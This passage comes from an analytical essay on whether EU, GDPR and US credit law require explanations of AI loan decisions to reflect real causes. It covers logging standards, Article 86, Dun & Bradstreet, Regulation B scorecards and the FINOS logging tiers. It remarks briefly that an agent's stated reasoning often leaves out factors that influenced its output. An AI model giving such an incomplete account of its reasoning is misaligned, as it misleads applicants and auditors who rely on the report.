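The European Commission says that CEN and CENELEC missed their original August 2025 deadline for the standards, and that following the standards is voluntary. The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was in public enquiry until 20 August 2026. Mahale could not establish what it requires, because drafts at that stage are not public, so it may require much more than Article 12 does. He also found no AI Act standard with a published reference in the Official Journal.

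An international project, ISO/IEC 24970, also covers logging by AI systems. Following it would create the legal presumption only if the EU publishes a reference to the standard.

### What an explanation or an investigation must cover

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

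Mahale argues that neither part covers how the system produced its output. That seems right if a loan officer weighs the agent's recommendation against other evidence, since the officer can explain that weighing without knowing what happened inside the agent. The argument is less convincing if the officer accepts every recommendation, because the main elements of the decision are then whatever led the agent to recommend refusing the loan. In that case, "the system advised against it" would hardly be a meaningful explanation.

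In that case, the bank would have to find out what caused the output. The company that built the system is usually better able to test it, but has no duty to the applicant under Article 86.

Article 73(6) comes closer to requiring providers to establish causes. After reporting a serious incident, a provider has to investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Rerunning a copy of the agent should comply with this rule, but rewriting the agent's instructions without saving the old version might not. The article doesn't specify what records the investigation should use, so a provider that never stored the prompt could comply and still be unable to rerun the case.

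The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the Commission's AI Office a new power to order companies to explain the AI systems it supervises and to keep any data needed to assess compliance. Companies that give the office incorrect or misleading information can face fines. Such an order may preserve the evidence for a causal test, but only if the company still has it when the order arrives.

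### Whether the right to an explanation already applies

The July amendment also postponed the Act's logging and documentation duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety laws to 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

Lawmakers did not defer the chapter that contains Articles 73 and 86. Mahale concludes that for about 16 months, people have a right to an explanation of an AI-assisted credit decision and providers must investigate serious incidents, but the Act does not require anyone to keep the records needed for either.

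The amendment did not change the date of Article 86, but it is doubtful that anybody can use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Article 6, which is part of Section 1 of the Act's third chapter (*AI Act Explorer*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, contents list). The amendment deferred that section along with the logging duty. If the rule that makes a credit system high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, there may be no system that the right covers before then. The only part of Section 1 that was not delayed is Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to issue guidelines on classification, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

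Mahale's reading has some support, since Annex III, which lists creditworthiness, is not among the deferred sections. Lawmakers also rewrote much of the Act in July and could have deferred Article 86. But being on the list doesn't necessarily make a system high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. Without Article 6, a bank couldn't tell whether its system qualified for an exemption.

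The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger problem for Mahale's claim. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers such as banks, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. This covers every credit system in use today. Read literally, the article therefore gives a bank's customers no right to an explanation now, and none after that date unless the system's design changes significantly.

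The European Union explains that the exemption also covers new units of a type and model already on the market, if the design is unchanged. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank has no such deadline.

Article 111(2) could be read more narrowly. The accompanying explanation is mostly about giving providers more time, while Article 86 is about deployers and the people affected by their decisions, so a court might decide that the exemption was not meant to remove the right to an explanation. Summaries of the timetable fit the later date but don't settle the question. The European Commission says the obligations for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a post on a law blog, gives the same date for the obligations of both providers and deployers.

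The same objections apply to the duty to investigate incidents, because Article 73 also concerns high-risk systems. So the gap Mahale describes is probably smaller than he suggests, but only because the rights and duties on one side of it may not have taken effect either.

### The logic involved in an automated decision

An applicant who wants an explanation today has a stronger case under the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. When a company makes a significant, fully automated decision about a person, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear whether this meant a general description of the system or an account of the individual decision.

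In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand either.

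The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. A company can work out this counterfactual by intervention. Suppose a loan agent refuses an applicant who earns €1,800 a month. The bank reruns the application with higher incomes, holding everything else fixed, and finds that the agent reliably approves it at €2,100 or more. The bank can then tell the applicant this without relying on the agent's own account of its reasoning.

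Such an answer can still leave out a cause. If a missed payment was also enough for a refusal, raising the income alone would not change the decision, which is the overdetermination problem again. If the agent refused because of an instruction to approve fewer loans that week, varying the applicant's data might not reveal the instruction. That instruction could well count as part of the procedure "actually applied", even though it isn't personal data.

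A company can't refuse to explain just by claiming that its method is a trade secret. If it makes that claim, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The judgment doesn't require companies to keep a replayable record, so the bank may no longer have the model that made the decision when the applicant asks. The GDPR's storage limits also discourage companies from keeping personal data just in case somebody asks.

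### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law comes closest to requiring causal faithfulness. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for them. The regulation's official commentary says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When the lender uses a credit-scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

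Together these rules prohibit naming a factor that played no part and omitting one that did, two of the errors described at the beginning. They don't quite require causal faithfulness, because a lender can consider a factor that makes no difference to the outcome. The commentary also doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor they name counted against the applicant.

Unlike the AI Act, the commentary explains how a lender can identify the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. The table shows this for an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100.

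| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Time at current address | 18 | 17 | none |
| **Total** | **68** | **102** | |

The lender would name payment history first and income second. Because the scorecard simply adds up points, each shortfall is also the effect of an intervention, the amount the applicant's total would rise if that factor were at the average. Raising only payment history to the average would bring the total to 93, and raising only income would bring it to 78, neither of which passes. Raising both would bring it to 103, which passes. A test that changed one factor at a time and looked only at the decision would therefore have found no reason for the refusal.

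A language model doesn't award a fixed number of points for each factor. The effect of a low income may depend on everything else in the application, so the lender can't look up how many points the applicant fell short on each factor. The commentary allows other methods if they give substantially similar results, but it doesn't explain how to check this for a system without a scorecard. The lender would have to vary the agent's inputs and observe how its output changes. Copying the agent's stated reasoning into the notice would be risky, because such reasoning often omits factors that influenced the answer.

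In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithm is too complicated to explain. It also warned that methods for explaining a model's output afterwards are approximations, which lenders have to be able to validate. The circular interpreted existing duties. The requirement to give accurate reasons comes from Regulation B and its commentary, and does not depend on the circular.

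Regulation B also requires most lenders to keep the application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs. The rule therefore preserves many of the inputs that a tester would want to change. It doesn't clearly cover the model or its random draws, which the tester would also need to replay the original decision.

### Guidance that asks for causes

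Some voluntary guidance goes further than the law. The recommendations from Singapore quoted earlier would have developers log how retrieved information influenced decisions, and they list causal attribution as a component of auditability. But they don't name an experiment that would establish this influence, so the log entry could be just the agent's own claim.

FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, a framework from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, goes into more detail. It describes four tiers of logging:

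- Tier 0 keeps almost nothing, for low-stakes uses where a data leak would be worse than a missing record.
- Tier 1 records inputs, prompts, tool calls and outcomes, so that engineers can reproduce a problem in a test environment.
- Tier 2 adds reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call.
- Tier 3 adds fuller reasoning, more context and protection against tampering.

FINOS describes Tier 1 as enough to show "what happened" but not "why it happened". It starts recording reasons at Tier 2, which adds only the agent's own account. Tier 1 may be more valuable for finding causes, because an engineer who can reproduce a loan refusal can also change the applicant's income and see whether the agent still refuses.

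Under the framework, organisations should also document why an agent chose one tool and rejected others, and what determined each value it passed to a tool. The framework includes no test for whether these entries are true. According to the framework, some model providers hide part of their models' reasoning, which makes a full Tier 3 record impossible.

According to FINOS, Tier 3 satisfies Article 12(1) of the AI Act, and Tiers 0 and 1 fall short for high-risk systems. The text of Article 12 doesn't seem to support the claim about Tier 1. It requires a system to be able to log events relevant to the article's three purposes, but it does not require the agent to write down its reasons.

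*Task 4*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is more cautious. It says most AI outputs rest on correlations, and tells organisations to check whether those correlations make sense in the case at hand. In its example, a model rejects a job candidate because long periods of unemployment are correlated with poor work. The candidate was unemployed while caring for family, so a reviewer should ask whether the correlation applies. The ICO says there is "no simple technical tool" for deciding which correlations reasonably explain an outcome, and leaves that decision to people who know the field and the circumstances.

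This is good advice for judging whether a decision was justified. Unemployment may not cause poor work, and rerunning the model couldn't show whether it does. But the employer can find out whether the employment gap caused the rejection by removing it from the application and running the model again.

Following the ICO's advice could even make an explanation less faithful. The ICO asks staff to pick out the factors they consider legitimate and build these into the reasons they give. If staff decide that the employment gap is not a legitimate factor, they should also reconsider the rejection. If they keep the rejection and explain it by a lack of recent training, the candidate gets a respectable reason but isn't told what caused the rejection.
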